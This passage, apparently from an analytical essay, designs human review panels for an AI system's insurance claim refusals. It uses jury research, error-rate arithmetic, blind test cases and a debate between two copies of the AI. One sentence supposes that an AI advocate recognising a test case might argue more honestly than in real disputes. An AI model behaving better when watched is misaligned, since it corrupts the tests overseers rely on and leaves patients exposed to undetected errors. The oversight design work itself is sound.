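None of these studies can show which verdicts were right, but a simple calculation explains why the form of the questions could affect accuracy. Suppose the panel judges each of four points correctly 80% of the time, and a wrong decision depends on only one false point. The result depends on which side has to win all four:

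| Rule | Wrong refusals overturned (r) | Right refusals overturned (f) |
|---|---|---|
| The patient must prove all four points | 41% | 10% |
| The insurer must prove all four points | 90% | 59% |

The panel judges each point equally well under both rules. A list of questions that looks neutral can therefore work like a much stricter or much looser standard for overturning decisions. To avoid this, the insurer could have members answer the narrow questions first and then make a separate overall ruling, instead of calculating the ruling from the answers.

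Courts in New Zealand use a similar method, giving jurors a series of written factual questions that leads them through the law to a verdict. Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Fact-Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law*, compared 287 jurors given such questions in real trials with 176 Australian jurors given standard instructions. The New Zealanders were better at applying the law to test scenarios, but no better at recalling or recognising legal concepts. The groups came from different countries, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. Trood, Spivak and Ogloff found that fact-based instructions didn't make juries agree with judges more often, although jurors seemed to understand the judge better.

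Breaking up the evidence itself may make a panel less reliable. *Diverging Decisions?* cites experiments by Pennington and Hastie in which people's verdicts matched the evidence less well when they received it item by item than when they received it as a story. The advocates should probably present a connected case before the panel turns to the questions.

### Private votes and the number needed

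Members should write down their ruling and their confidence before discussion can influence either. A coordinator could collect the votes and keep them secret while the panel goes through the evidence, so nobody has a public position to defend.

Requiring unanimity is one way to make a majority listen to a dissenter, and Hans concludes that it promotes more rigorous discussion. It also makes overturning a refusal very difficult if the refusal stands whenever the panel disagrees. Suppose each of five members is right 70% of the time and they vote independently. The error rate after review would be as follows:

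| Disputed refusals that are wrong (e) | 3 votes to overturn | 4 votes to overturn | 5 votes to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 7% | 9% |
| 30% | 16% | 16% | 25% |
| 50% | 16% | 25% | 42% |

If the members vote privately without discussing the case, a unanimity rule would correct only 17% of wrong refusals. Discussion would produce more unanimous panels. When e is 30%, requiring three votes gives the same error rate as requiring four, but it corrects more wrong refusals and causes more needless payments.

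### Sending uncertain cases to a specialist

The insurer could ask an independent doctor to decide every case with a 3–2 vote, whichever side is ahead, instead of letting the refusal stand. With the same five members, 56% of cases would produce a clear vote of 4–1 or 5–0, and these votes would be right 94% of the time. The doctor would decide the other 44%. If the doctor is right in 90% of those, the overall error rate would be 7.5%, compared with 16% for a panel that decides every case by majority and 10% for a doctor who decides every case alone and is right in 90% of them.

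Cases that divide the panel are probably harder for doctors too. If the doctor is right in only 80% of them, the overall error rate rises to 12%. The savings also depend on how often the panel is divided, because each hearing already takes five people's time.

Shared errors are a greater danger. If one case in five misleads everyone, as in the earlier example, the panel will be unanimously wrong in those cases and the doctor will never see them. The overall error rate would then be 26%, even with a doctor who is right 90% of the time. The insurer should also send the doctor a random sample of unanimous rulings. This would reveal the problem, though it wouldn't correct errors outside the sample.

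The insurer could also refer cases in which members' confidence is low, using its own results to choose the cut-off.

### Test cases with known answers

To measure r and f, the insurer could mix disputes with known answers into the panel's ordinary work, without telling the members which they are. If the panel overturns 45 of 60 wrong refusals and 12 of 60 correct ones, r is 75% and f is 20%. The insurer could then estimate e by having a doctor review a random sample of real disputes.

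Good test cases are hard to find. The insurer could use refusals that were later shown to be wrong, such as when someone found that a clerk had misread a record or when a larger medical trial settled the question. It could also plant a mistake in a file, such as a wrong age for the patient. But a planted mistake may be easier to notice than one an AI system makes, so the results could overstate the panel's reliability. An advocate that recognised a test case might also argue it more honestly than a real one.

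A small number of test cases can also mislead. Suppose each panel hears 20 test cases, and the insurer retrains or replaces any panel that gets 12 or fewer right. A panel that is normally right 75% of the time would fail about 10% of the time, while one that is right 60% of the time would pass 42% of the time. To estimate r to within about ten percentage points, the insurer would need about 75 wrong refusals. It could reach that number sooner by pooling results from all its panels, but the estimate would then describe the procedure rather than any one panel.

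Retraining should include telling members which test cases they got wrong and why. If most panels fail on the same kind of argument, replacing members won't help, so the insurer should change the tutorial or send disputes of that kind straight to a doctor.

### A procedure for the invented case

For the patient whose treatment the AI system refused, a hearing could work like this:

1. An office independent of the insurer draws five people from a standing pool with varied backgrounds. They watch a 15-minute tutorial on control groups and error rates, which representatives of patients and insurers have both approved, and take a short test.
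2. A neutral doctor, who doesn't know what the AI system decided, answers two questions in writing: whether the medical trials included patients like this one, and whether the patient has already tried the usual alternatives.
3. Two copies of the same AI system argue for the patient and the insurer. They have the same records, the same word limit and the same number of claims, and software checks their quotations. Chance decides who speaks first.
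4. Members can consult a short notebook and send questions to the neutral doctor. They then answer a few narrow questions about the evidence.
5. Each member privately records a ruling, a confidence rating and the most important fact on each side. The coordinator reads out the facts without names, the panel discusses them, and everyone votes again in private.
6. Four votes in both rounds for the same side settle the case. Otherwise a second doctor decides, because the first might repeat an earlier mistake.
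7. About one hearing in ten is a test case, and the second doctor also reviews a random sample of the panel's clear rulings.

The evidence for these choices varies a good deal:

| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Varied backgrounds | Mock juries, which measured the quality of discussion |
| Tutorial and notebook | Mock juries, which measured knowledge more than verdicts |
| Limits on what the neutral doctor answers | Real and mock juries for the risk of deference, but no test of this remedy |
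| Hiding the AI's decision from the doctor | Experiments in which people saw an AI's assessment before giving their own view |
| Checked quotations and a word limit | AI experiments, including some with AI judges |
| Equal records and a limit on claims | Neither; the case for them comes from economic theory and arithmetic |
| Narrow questions before an overall ruling | Real and mock juries, with mixed results |
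| Private votes before discussion | Jury research on majorities and AI experiments on confidence |
| Reading out facts without names | Neither, though research on groups shows why members overlook facts |
| Four votes, or referral to a doctor | Calculation, with some support from AI experiments on confidence |
| Test cases and replacement of weak panels | Neither |

The whole procedure would cost far more than having a doctor read the file. An insurer could first test it on a few hundred old disputes, with a doctor judging the same cases separately. If the doctor alone made fewer mistakes, the insurer would need another reason to keep the panel, such as giving patients a hearing before people who don't work for the company.
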